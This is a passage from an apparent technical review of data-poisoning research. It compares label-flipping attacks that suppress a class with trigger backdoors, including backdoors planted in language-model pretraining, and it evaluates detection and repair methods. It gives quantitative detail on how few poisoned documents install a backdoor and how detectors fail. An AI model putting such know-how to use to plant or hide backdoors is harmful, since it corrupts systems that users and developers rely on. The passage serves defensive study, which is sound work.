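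Poison without a trigger seems to behave differently. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. Larger models lost more of the effect in this experiment, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

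The two studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Graf and colleagues measured which of two sentences a model assigned a higher probability, and they mostly used smaller models. The trigger may also matter. Clean examples that lack the trigger don't train the model to change its response to it, and their lack of a trigger is also why a backdoor need not harm clean accuracy. A general bias affects ordinary text, so ordinary examples have more chances to change it.

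### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

In theory, for learners that minimise training error, suppressing a fixed share of a class takes more poisoned examples as the training set grows, while installing a backdoor does not.

The results of Souly and colleagues agree with the theory for simple backdoors. In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked at shares of the training data that differed by a factor of more than 20. But model size increased along with the amount of data, and Souly and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The two smaller models provide a partial check, since each was trained on three amounts of data over a fourfold range. The fine-tuning experiments test dilution better because they kept the model the same while the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

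The pretraining experiments tested only three quantities of poison, so they also can't show exactly how close to constant the required number of documents is. If the minimum had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, 100 would still have failed and 250 would still have succeeded at every model size. The backdoors developed at similar points in training across model sizes, which makes a large increase unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

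The main experiments of Hu and colleagues cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters, because every model received the same number and the same share. Some additional runs reduced the poison but kept the amount of training data the same, so the number and the share fell together. For the largest model and the rare string, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.01% of the data lowered success from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of its 32 responses succeeded. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the success rate was 1.4%.

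In another group of runs, each model's training set was proportional to its size. The next table shows the three rare-string runs that used the same number of poisoned documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Prompts with at least one success in 32 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
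| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results are not similar, as we would expect if the number of documents alone decided success, and the smallest model does not have the highest rate, as we would expect if the share did. But each row is a single run, and in the main experiments the rare string's results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model varied between 0.3% and 9.4% from one run to the next. These rows show at most that 50,000 documents do not guarantee a strong backdoor of this kind.

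The backdoor failed in all five additional runs with 250 documents, which between them covered all three model sizes and both triggers. This does not contradict the results of Souly and colleagues, who measured their backdoor before any post-training and only needed the model to produce gibberish. That is a much simpler behaviour than writing a particular command in a format the model learns only later.

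The documents also differed in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the table above implies about 200 tokens for those of Hu and colleagues. In total tokens, 250 of the longer documents equal about 2,100 of the shorter ones. Length does not explain the whole difference, because even 2,500 of the shorter documents had almost no effect. The number of poisoned documents needed probably varies between backdoors, even if it stays roughly the same for a particular backdoor as the clean data grows.

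An attacker has to publish more documents than end up in the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comments would survive web crawling and filtering, and from this estimated that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to a million web pages to get 250 documents into a training set.

For clean performance, the share of poison is probably the more useful measure. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poison with no trigger raised a language model's perplexity on clean text. The increase was approximately proportional to a power of the poisoned share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. They prove that if the training loss changes smoothly with the share, the exponent should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents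 they measured were not whole numbers, so this account is incomplete.

Halder and colleagues' explanation involves data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of these examples protects a model against poison but also discards some of that information, and the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share raised to a power that depends on q, which describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. The power is q/(q + 2) when the numbers of parameters and training examples grow together, and 2 − 2/q when examples greatly outnumber parameters. If q is 4, reducing the poisoned share a thousandfold reduces the damage about a hundredfold in the first case and about 32,000-fold in the second. Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than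 backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall degradation. A few hundred documents among billions of tokens can install a simple backdoor, but overall degradation would be very hard to detect at that share.

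## Experiments that try both attacks on the same data

Most of the results so far come from papers that tried only one attack, so differences in data, models and training could explain part of the contrast between suppression and backdoors. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Schwarzschild and colleagues found in a 2021 benchmark that how well backdoors and targeted poisoning work can vary substantially with the training procedure, architecture and dataset. A few studies reduce this problem by running label flipping and a backdoor under the same conditions.

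### Random label flips

*Empirical Evaluation*, by Toshif Khan and Muhammad Abusaqer, used two standard image collections with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), with 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each. It tested three simple classifiers: logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separate classes with flat boundaries, and a random forest, which combines 100 decision trees. The poisoning rates were 5, 10 and 20%.

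Label flipping lowered clean accuracy by up to 7.05 points for logistic regression and 6.6 points for the support vector machine, but by at most 0.75 points for the random forest. The backdoors lowered it by at most 3.3 points, and usually by less than one. Across all poisoning rates, the backdoored models assigned the attacker's label to between 96.7% and 100% of triggered images from other classes. The random forest, which lost the least accuracy to label flipping, assigned that label to at least 99.2% of them.

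Khan and Abusaqer conclude that label flipping shows up in standard metrics while backdoors stay hidden. However, they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels, so their experiment compares backdoors with general degradation, not suppression. Even at the 20% rate, about 80% of each class kept its correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels accounted for only about 2%. If all 400 flips in a 5% run had fallen on one class, they would have relabelled half of its roughly 800 training images. Khan and Abusaqer did not test this, and they report only class averages, not the recall for each class.

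Each result also comes from a single run. The random forest's loss on the clothing images shrank from 0.7 points to 0.2 as the poisoning rate rose from 5% to 20%, so differences of less than a point are probably noise.

### Relabelling a single class

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, come closer to a real comparison of the two aims. They studied federated learning, in which participants train a shared model on data that stay on their own devices and a server averages the results. They started with a pretrained network that classified sketches of ten kinds of object with about 97.6% accuracy. Ten simulated participants trained only its last layer for 50 rounds. In one set of runs, dishonest participants relabelled all their circles as donuts. In another, they added a trigger to some of their other sketches and labelled those as donuts.

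When the attackers relabelled 21.4% of all the circles, the model misclassified 0.6% of test circles as donuts, the same as without an attack. This error rate rose to 12.6% when they relabelled 64.3% of the circles, and to 97.8% when they relabelled all of them. The number of dishonest participants mattered less than how many circles they held. Five of the ten participants were dishonest in the run with 21.4% of circles relabelled, but only three were in the run with 64.3%.

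Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the 64.3% run and by 9.7 points when every circle had the wrong label. Circles made up a tenth of the test set, and errors on them account for almost all of the drop in both runs, so the attack barely affected accuracy on the other classes. The class-share bound predicted the drop almost exactly.

The backdoor worked without such a majority. With the trigger on 6.8% of the training sketches, the model classified 21.9% of triggered sketches as donuts, compared with 0.4% for the clean model. With the trigger on 20%, the figure rose to 54.7%. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively. For a similar amount of poison (888 relabelled circles against 843 triggered sketches), label flipping reduced accuracy almost four times as much as the backdoor did.

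The pattern for circles roughly agrees with the proof by Jagielski and colleagues for learners that follow the majority label in each group, although a strict majority rule would have misclassified every circle at 64.3%. The model may have still classified some circles correctly because its original training included 403 of the 500 test circles with correct labels, an overlap that Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge. The frozen layers also made the backdoor harder to install, because the last layer could use only the trace of the trigger that earlier layers passed on. Both attacks were still getting stronger at the end of some runs, and each setting had only one run.

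### Did 48 labels hide the trucks?

A much smaller attack seems to have had a much larger effect in an experiment on sound. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a small neural network to identify six types of vehicle from about 9,600 recordings made at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. After Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the data, as cars, the network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three runs. Clean accuracy was 87.6% with and without the attack.

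Dahme then added a trigger to the relabelled recordings. The resulting network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars, whether or not the trigger was present. Dahme attributes this to the poisoning having used about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data, which left too few for the network to learn the class. The backdoor had therefore become ordinary label flipping.

This explanation assumes that the clean network could recognise trucks. Dahme gives that network's rate of truck-to-car errors only as approximately zero, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. If the clean network recognised nearly all trucks, the poisoned network's failure on 96% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. Dahme attributes this to ordinary variation between training runs, without reporting how large that variation was. The near-zero error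 rate and the unchanged accuracy could both be right if the clean network misclassified most trucks as something other than cars, such as buses, or if the poisoned network happened to do better on other vehicles. A simpler explanation is that the clean network already misclassified many trucks as cars.

A network that labelled every recording a car would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than Dahme's clean network. If the clean network got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of all the other vehicles. In the largest attack, Dahme reports flipping 192 trucks, more than the 182 or so in the training data. If that run relabelled every training truck, the network had no examples of trucks to learn from. Accuracy still fell by only 1.2 points, less than half the drop that would have followed if the clean network had recognised every truck.

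Other work on traffic sounds shows that unpoisoned networks can miss most trucks. For *IDMT-Traffic*, Abeßer, Gourishetti and colleagues (2021) recorded 4,718 passing vehicles in Germany, including 3,903 cars and 511 trucks. One of their networks misclassified 60.2% of the test trucks as cars and correctly identified 38.8%. They attribute this to cars and trucks sounding similar. Their test was harder than Dahme's in one respect, because the test recordings came from a road with a higher speed limit than the training roads.

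Giving the classes equal weight in training may not help much. In *Improved Vehicle Sub-type Classification for Acoustic Traffic Monitoring* (2023), it raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for trucks only from 0.35 to 0.41. But trucks are not always hard to classify by sound. The model in *MVD* (2023) had an F1 score of 0.57 for trucks on the German recordings and at least 0.95 on two other datasets. The only evidence for Dahme's own dataset is informal. UiA's *Automatic Detection of Vehicles based on Sound*, a blog post about a student project at the University of Agder in Norway, reports that a naive model trained on these recordings soon favours the common classes and ignores the rest.

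The comparison with circles and donuts also counts against Dahme's explanation. Relabelling 21.4% of the circles had no effect, whereas relabelling 26% of the trucks supposedly destroyed the class. This contrast is only suggestive because, unlike the truck network, the sketch network could already recognise circles well at the start and had balanced classes.

The study still shows that the poisoned network missed nearly all the test trucks and that its overall accuracy did not reveal this. It does not prove that 48 wrong labels caused the misses. The percentages imply that the test set had about 39 trucks, since 37 out of 39 is 94.87%, so a single truck changes the error rate by 2.6 points. Dahme acknowledges that the class was small and that the study used only one architecture. A table showing how the clean network classified each type of vehicle would largely settle whether the wrong labels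 were the cause.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of backdoors installed by changing only labels, includes a control that Dahme's experiment lacks. It measures how often a model trained on correct labels already makes the error the attacker wants. Such a model classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be evidence of a weak backdoor for trucks and deer, but of no backdoor for dogs and cats.

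### When a failed backdoor becomes suppression

A failed backdoor can suppress a class, though Dahme's trucks may be a poor example of this. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some pictures of one class and labels them as another. If the model can detect the trigger and has plenty of clean pictures of the first class, it will normally rely on the trigger, as in BadNets. If clean pictures are scarce or the trigger is hard to detect, the poisoned pictures act like ordinary mislabeled ones, and the model misclassifies pictures of the first class with or without the trigger.

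The outcome depends on more than the share of a class that is poisoned. In their 20% runs, Khan and Abusaqer added the trigger and a wrong label to about 22% of the images in every class except the attacker's target class. Dahme poisoned a similar share of trucks, 26%. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors worked almost perfectly, and clean accuracy on the digits fell by at most 1.15 points. Their trigger was easy for the models to detect, and each class still had over 600 clean images. Dahme's network trained on about 134 clean trucks and over 40 times as many cars.

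A model can also be confused for a while before it learns the trigger. When all ten participants in the sketch experiment were dishonest, clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points in the first ten rounds, then recovered more than half of that loss. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the recovery to the last layer learning to separate triggered sketches from clean ones. If a model never learns to separate them, the confusion remains, as it did with Kaneko's hard trigger rule.

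Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring errors on the class in a clean model and a poisoned one, with and without the trigger. With a working backdoor, only the poisoned model makes many errors, and only when the trigger is present. With suppression, the poisoned model makes many errors with or without the trigger, while the clean model makes few. If the clean model also makes many errors, the class was hard to learn from the start. Dahme gives both figures for the poisoned network, but only an approximate figure without the trigger for the clean one. Adding the trigger to buses or trams would also have helped show whether the network had learned the trigger at all.

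The same ambiguity affects other work on unbalanced data. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, added triggers to handwritten digits from rare classes and relabelled them as the most common class. The attack succeeded more often as the classes became more unequal in size, even though the number of poisoned images stayed the same. They attribute this to the model's bias towards the common class. But that bias also makes an unpoisoned model misclassify rare digits, so the trigger may not have caused all of the increase.

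### Poisoned examples supplied at use

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks on models that classify rows of a table. The user supplies labelled rows along with the rows to classify, and the model infers the task from them without changing its parameters. Nassiri and colleagues poisoned the supplied rows, so their experiment is not training-data poisoning in the usual sense. A user can undo the harm by replacing the poisoned rows, whereas replacing poisoned training data does not repair a model that has already trained on it.

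The task was to separate network attacks from harmless traffic, using 2,000 labelled rows. Without poisoning, two models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, classified over 99% of the test rows correctly. The researchers first tried label flipping, marking some attacks as harmless. At rates up to 10%, this barely reduced accuracy on the first of their two datasets. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still scored 98.9%, but TabICL fell to 88.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points over five trials. With a backdoor, poisoning ten rows, or 0.5%, made the two models classify 95.9% and 99.7% of triggered attacks as harmless. Even with the trigger in 20% of the rows, accuracy on test data without the trigger stayed above 99.8%.

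These flips all relabeled network attacks as harmless, unlike those of Khan and Abusaqer, so they are a suppression attack in form. However, Nassiri and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not the share of network attacks that the models missed. If half of the test rows were attacks and all of TabICL's additional errors were missed attacks, it missed about 23% of them. The backdoor was strong partly because its trigger was deliberately extreme, and such a trigger would stand out in real traffic data.

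They also included XGBoost, a conventional model that has to train on each task, and found that neither attack affected it. These tests did not measure its resistance to poisoning, because they trained it on clean rows. In another test, they changed no labels or values, but chose genuine examples that closely resembled the opposite class for up to 20% of the supplied rows. This did not systematically reduce accuracy in any of the three models.

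### Accuracy, target damage and per-class scores

The table shows the four comparisons that report clean accuracy for both attacks. For the tabular models, the baseline is accuracy with randomly chosen, unaltered rows.

| Study | Attack | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Target damage or attack success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and Abusaqer | Random label flips, 5–20% | −7.05 to −0.2 | No chosen target | Does not test suppression |
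| Khan and Abusaqer | Backdoor, 5–20% | −3.3 to +0.15 | 96.7–100% of triggered images | One run per setting |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | All circles relabelled as donuts | −9.7 | Circle-to-donut errors up 97.2 points | Test images overlap with earlier training data |
| Perifanis and Pavlidis | Backdoor, 20% of sketches | −0.8 | 54.7% of triggered sketches | Only the last layer could learn |
| Dahme | 48 trucks relabelled as cars | 0.0 | 95.7% of trucks called cars | Clean error rate doubtful |
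| Dahme | The same, with a trigger | −0.2 | 94.9% of trucks, with or without the trigger | About 39 test trucks |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Attacks relabelled as harmless, 20% | −13.1 to −0.3 | Not reported | No recall for network attacks |
| Nassiri and colleagues | Backdoor, 0.5% of rows | No loss even at 20% on one dataset | 95.9–100% of triggered attacks | Poisons rows at use; extreme trigger |

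Dahme also lists the checks that would reveal each attack, and says that per-class scores reveal label flipping but not backdoors. The list is based on judgement rather than testing, but the claim about label flipping is sound for an attack on a whole class. In the sketch experiment, recall for circles collapsed when every circle had the wrong label, and per-class scores would have shown this.

The second half holds only for a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact on inputs without the trigger. Dahme's backdoored network missed 94.87% of trucks with no trigger present, so per-class scores would have exposed it as easily as the network with flipped labels. The BadNets traffic-sign networks also lost accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) notes that the drop in clean accuracy from FLIP,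 an attack that installs a backdoor by changing only labels, looks much larger within the attacked class. Low recall in one class can therefore be a sign of either attack, and normal recall in every class is evidence only against the suppression of a whole class.

### Limiting and undoing the damage

The two attacks also differ in what happens when a developer finds some of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) installed a backdoor in a model using 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (1% of the data) and, in a separate experiment, swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs (10%). The label swap made the model confuse cats and dogs, so it resembles suppression but affects two classes.

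They then removed part of the poison and retrained the model from scratch. For cats and dogs, accuracy improved steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. Each wrong label offsets a correct one, so removing even a few helps. For the backdoor, removing poisoned images made no difference until they had removed at least 80% of them. About 100 remaining images were enough to keep the backdoor working, which fits the finding that a backdoor depends on a roughly fixed number of examples.

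Another method weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known poisoned images than for the rest of the data. It removed the backdoor when the developers knew only 10% of the poisoned images, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 8.9 points. It had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor depended heavily on a few parameters, while the confusion was spread more evenly through the network. A repair that changes only a few parameters can therefore remove a backdoor, but there are no obvious parameters for it to change when the poison suppresses a class.

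Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a defence that worked against both attacks. The server keeps 1,000 clean sketches and uses them to compute its own update in each round. It gives more weight to participants whose updates point in a similar direction to its own, and limits the size of all updates. With three of the ten participants dishonest, the defence reduced circle-to-donut errors from 12.6% to 0.8% and the backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8%, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy. When all ten were dishonest, it hardly helped, because every participant's update was poisoned. The model still classified 97.8% of circles as donuts, and the backdoor worked on 50.2% of triggered sketches.

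## Tests of methods for detecting each attack

A defender can look for poisoning in the training data, in how the model learns from each example, in the finished model's test scores, or in its internal features and parameters. A company that collects its own data and trains its own model can check all four. A customer who downloads a finished model can check only the test scores and the internal features and parameters.

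Most tests of detectors report a detection rate, the share of poisoned examples or models that the detector flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of clean ones that it flags. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because there are so many clean examples. If 25 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags about 500 clean ones. Many papers also report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned example a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

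### Label audits

A label audit checks whether each label fits the content of its example. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, by Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam, tested such audits against FLIP, the attack that installs a backdoor by changing only labels. FLIP changed 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. The audit that performed best in most of the tests has four steps.

1. DINOv2, a public image encoder that has never seen the dataset's labels, turns each training image into a list of features.
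2. The audit averages the features of all images with the same label. Because wrong labels distort these averages, it drops the 20% of images furthest from each average and computes it again.
3. Each image receives a score, which is its similarity to the best-matching other class minus its similarity to the class on its label.
4. The defender deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

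Dey and Islam found that the choice of features matters more than the choice of score. They tried a simpler check, which counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label, on an attack that made the model classify dogs with the trigger as cats. The check's AUROC was 0.967 with DINOv2 features but only 0.546, barely better than guessing, with features from the poisoned model. It was 0.995 with features from the same network trained on correct labels, so the poisoned model's features fail because training has already fitted them to the wrong labels.

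The table gives the results after retraining, averaged over three runs. Attack success is the share of triggered images from the first class that the model assigned to the second. SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, searches the poisoned model's features. A model trained on correct labels had a clean accuracy of 92.6%.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
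|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs to cats | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs to cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs to cats | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The audit improved clean accuracy in both cases because the wrong labels had been lowering it. In the attack on trucks, the audit had to delete 69 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of the wrong labels, while SPECTRE had to delete 8,555. In the attack on dogs, the audit had to delete 2,082 correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE did not catch 90% of the wrong labels even after deleting half of every class.

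Similar classes are harder to audit. Before running any attack, Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class would pass the neighbour check if they carried the other class's label. The count was zero for trucks labelled as deer and 265 for dogs labelled as cats. Two other pairs of classes had counts of 72 and 82, and in both, about a quarter of triggered images still produced the attacker's label after the audit. A defender may therefore be able to use the count to judge whether an audit is likely to remove a backdoor completely, though only one of the four pairs had a count of zero.

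A method can have a better detection score and still leave a model more vulnerable to attack. Confident Learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, had a slightly higher AUROC on the dogs than the DINOv2 audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate after retraining was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the DINOv2 audit. AUROC depends on the ranking of all 50,000 images, while deletion affects only the few thousand ranked highest. The tests also assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence. When the attacker knew which audit the defender would use, the DINOv2 audit found only 1.4% of the wrong labels on the dogs.

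Dey and Islam tested only backdoors, but their audit compares labels with content and needs no trigger, so it should also find many of the flipped labels in a suppression attack. Such an attack gives activation clustering less to detect. That method does not check labels against content but looks for an unusual cluster within each class, and in these tests the cluster existed only because the model had learned the trigger. Replacing the model's features with DINOv2 features lowered the method's AUROC within the cat class from 0.903 to 0.122. This reliance on a learned trigger is consistent with the method's poor results against attacks on subpopulations.

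### Cleaning from a few verified examples

Label audits are less useful against clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start instead from 22 images that an expert has examined, with two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two poisoned ones. They first train a network on a different dataset to place images of the same class close together. They then use this network to estimate the probability that each remaining training image is poisoned:

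P = Σ wⱼgⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight wⱼ grows exponentially with the similarity between that image and the one under test. The method deletes an image if P is at least one half, which happens only when the two poisoned examples together count for at least as much as the twenty clean ones.

Han and colleagues first tested the method on three clean-label attacks without triggers, each meant to make the model misclassify one particular test image. In every setting, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It deleted 769 to 995 images in total, and between a third and a half of these were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15% to 100% of trials without the method and in at most 5% with it. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

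The results for four clean-label backdoors were weaker. Before cleaning, the backdoors worked on 90% to 94% of triggered images, and afterwards on 13% to 46%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points for one backdoor and by at most half a point for the others. A rival method, FLARE, reduced attack success to 5% to 10% but left models with clean accuracy of only 46% to 55%.

Finding two poisoned images to start from may be difficult. Han and colleagues cite tests by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of correctly labeled poisoned images. The same work found that one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean reference images made one detector perform worse than random. Methods that learn what clean data look like from a trusted sample therefore depend heavily on how carefully someone checked that sample.

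The sample of verified clean images also has to cover every class. The method of Han and colleagues wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the sample had equal numbers from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when the sample was drawn at random, presumably because some classes then had few or no verified examples. If most of the wrongly removed images came from a small class, the cleaning itself could stop a model from learning that class. Comparing per-class recall before and after cleaning would test for this.

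### Signed records of where data came from

Data provenance records, which show where data came from and who changed it, can reveal tampering without anyone judging the content. For each example and its label, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if either one changes. The publisher then signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone who downloads the data can check the signature, recompute the hashes and reject examples that do not match.

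Such checks are especially useful for datasets distributed as lists of web links, because the content behind a link can change. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Han and colleagues, showed that someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images with captions, by buying expired web domains. Hashes made when the dataset was compiled would not match images substituted later. They would also not match images that a website had merely resized, so the check would discard some harmless images.

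This protection works equally well against suppression attacks and backdoors, but only for changes made after signing. If a contributor submits poisoned examples and the publisher signs them, the examples pass every check. A developer who later finds some poison from one contributor can still use the records to remove everything that contributor supplied. This matters because Goel and colleagues found that a backdoor can survive the removal of most of its poisoned examples.

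### How loss changes during training

A defender can also use a model's loss on each example, but a simple rule about high or low loss is unreliable. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that poisoned images had lower loss than clean ones throughout training when the backdoor worked on every class. Poisoned images often had higher loss than clean ones when the backdoor worked on only one source class, and always did in a clean-label attack.

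Gao and colleagues therefore look at how the loss fluctuates. They train a model normally and record its loss on every example after each epoch. They keep only the losses from after the model has nearly stopped improving, because poisoned and clean examples differ more clearly then. A small neural network compresses each example's remaining losses to reduce noise, and a Fourier transform separates them into slow and fast fluctuations. A clustering algorithm then looks for examples whose fluctuations differ from those of the main group. The algorithm can find just one group, which matters because most datasets are clean. When the researchers used an algorithm that always makes two groups, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

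The method detected 97.2% to 99.9% of poisoned images in tests with four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, and wrongly flagged at most 0.23% of clean ones. It also worked on sound, text and the task of estimating people's ages from photographs. The next table compares it with two earlier methods, which also need a trusted clean sample. Each pair of figures gives the detection rate, then the false-alarm rate.

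| Method | Clean-label backdoor | Backdoor limited to one source class | False alarms on clean CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 90.7%, 1.5% | 73.4%, 37.5% | 37.0% |
| Confusion training | 12.0%, 8.3% | 96.8%, 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Gao and colleagues | 95.5%, 0.6% | 97.6%, 0.5% | 1.2% |

The clean-label attack poisoned only 25 of 50,000 images. The method of Gao and colleagues found about 24 of them but also flagged about 300 clean images, so roughly one in 13 flagged images was poisoned. On the clean dataset, it flagged about 620 images (1.24%), while ASSET flagged over 18,000. Gao and colleagues' abstract gives 0.61% as the highest false-alarm rate in any evaluation, which leaves out the result on the clean dataset.

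Losing about 1% of the clean images should have little effect on clean accuracy, but the losses are not spread evenly. In two of the tests, the trained model also misclassified about 59% of the wrongly flagged images. Gao and colleagues regard these misclassified images as similar to noise, though some could be genuine but unusual members of a class.

All of these tests were on backdoors. The method relies on a model learning the trigger as a task separate from ordinary classification, but a suppression attack that only flips labels does not necessarily create a second task. The flipped examples may look more like ordinary labelling mistakes, so the detection rates above may not apply to such an attack.

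### Recall on a suspected group

The most direct test for suppression is to measure recall for each class or group. Suppose a class has 50 test items and the model normally recognises 90% of them. The standard error, which describes how much the measured recall typically varies by chance, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042

or about 4 points. If recall falls to 50%, the drop of 40 points is more than nine standard errors. A model whose true recall was still 90% would do so badly about once in a trillion such tests. The attack is therefore plain to see, and the test costs no clean accuracy because it does not change the model.

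A fall to 80% is harder to interpret because chance alone would produce a recall of 80% or less about once in 40 tests. A developer who checked 1,000 healthy groups would therefore expect about 25 to score that low. The developer could collect more test items for those groups and measure them again.

Knowing which groups to check is the larger problem. Ten yes-or-no attributes of people in photographs, such as whether someone wears glasses, give about 59,000 possible groups if a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each attribute. Most groups will have few members in any test set, and with five items instead of 50, the standard error rises to 13 points. The clusters that Jagielski and colleagues attacked also had no names, so a developer who tested only by age, sex and race could miss them. A partial remedy would be to cluster the test data with an encoder that has not seen the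 suspect labels and measure recall within each cluster.

The example also assumes that someone knows the normal recall. Without a clean baseline, a recall of 50% could result from an attack or from a difficult class, like the trucks in the traffic recordings. An earlier version of the model, or one trained on a smaller trusted dataset, can serve as a rough baseline, but differences between the models add to the uncertainty.

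Poisoned test data can hide the damage. Developers often split one collection at random into training and test sets, so wrong labels end up in both. Suppose the task has two classes, and 40 of a group's 50 test items carry the attacker's wrong label. A poisoned model that gives the wrong label to 90% of the group's items, regardless of their test labels, will match about 37 of the 50 test labels and appear to be 74% accurate. A clean model that is right 90% of the time will match only about 13 and appear to be 26% accurate. The test labels must therefore come from a source the attacker could not influence.

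As Dahme noted, per-class scores cannot find a backdoor that leaves ordinary inputs alone.

### Trigger reconstruction

Someone who has a finished model but not its training data can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a widely used method, searches for a small change that makes the model assign images from other classes to that class. A trigger provides a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class should need a much smaller change than the others. The method flags any class whose change is unusually small.

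Ordinary models also have weak points that such a search can find. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, describe a case in which Neural Cleanse produced a pattern that no attacker had planted. It resembled an aeroplane, and the model classified images containing it as aeroplanes. To avoid this mistake, they repair a copy of the model with a small set of trusted images. They then search for an image change that causes errors in the original but not in the copy. Both models should share most ordinary weak points, so a change that affects only the original is more likely to be a planted trigger.

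For six attacks on CIFAR-10, this method separated poisoned models from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.76. On the larger ImageNet photographs, its AUROC was at least 0.95 for four attacks, but 0.55 and 0.63 for the other two. A method can also detect a backdoor without recovering the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that repairs based on a reconstructed trigger often failed because the reconstruction differed too much from the real trigger.

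Some classes have such distinctive features that they look suspicious to a backdoor detector even in a clean model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this problem by using ten clean images per class to learn which internal features normally identify that class. When a detector searches for inputs that the model assigns to the class, the method penalises inputs that use those features. If the search still finds an input that the model confidently assigns to the class, that is stronger evidence of a trigger. The paper adds this penalty to several existing detectors, including MMBD, which searches for inputs that produce extreme confidence in one class.

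The tests used ten clean and ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models for each attack, with five runs of each detector per model. The poisoning rates were the lowest that still gave a high attack success rate. A detection counted only if the method also identified the attacker's target class. The table covers eight attacks in which the trigger worked on every class.

| Detector | False alarms on clean models | Detection rate, small patch as trigger | Lowest and highest detection rate, eight attacks |
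|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 72% | 4–100% |
| UNICORN | 48% | 54% | 34–76% |
| PT-RED | 38% | 0% | 0–100% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 90% | 0–100% |
| MMBD | 14% | 82% | 0–100% |
| MMBD with the penalty | 4% | 92% | 36–100% |

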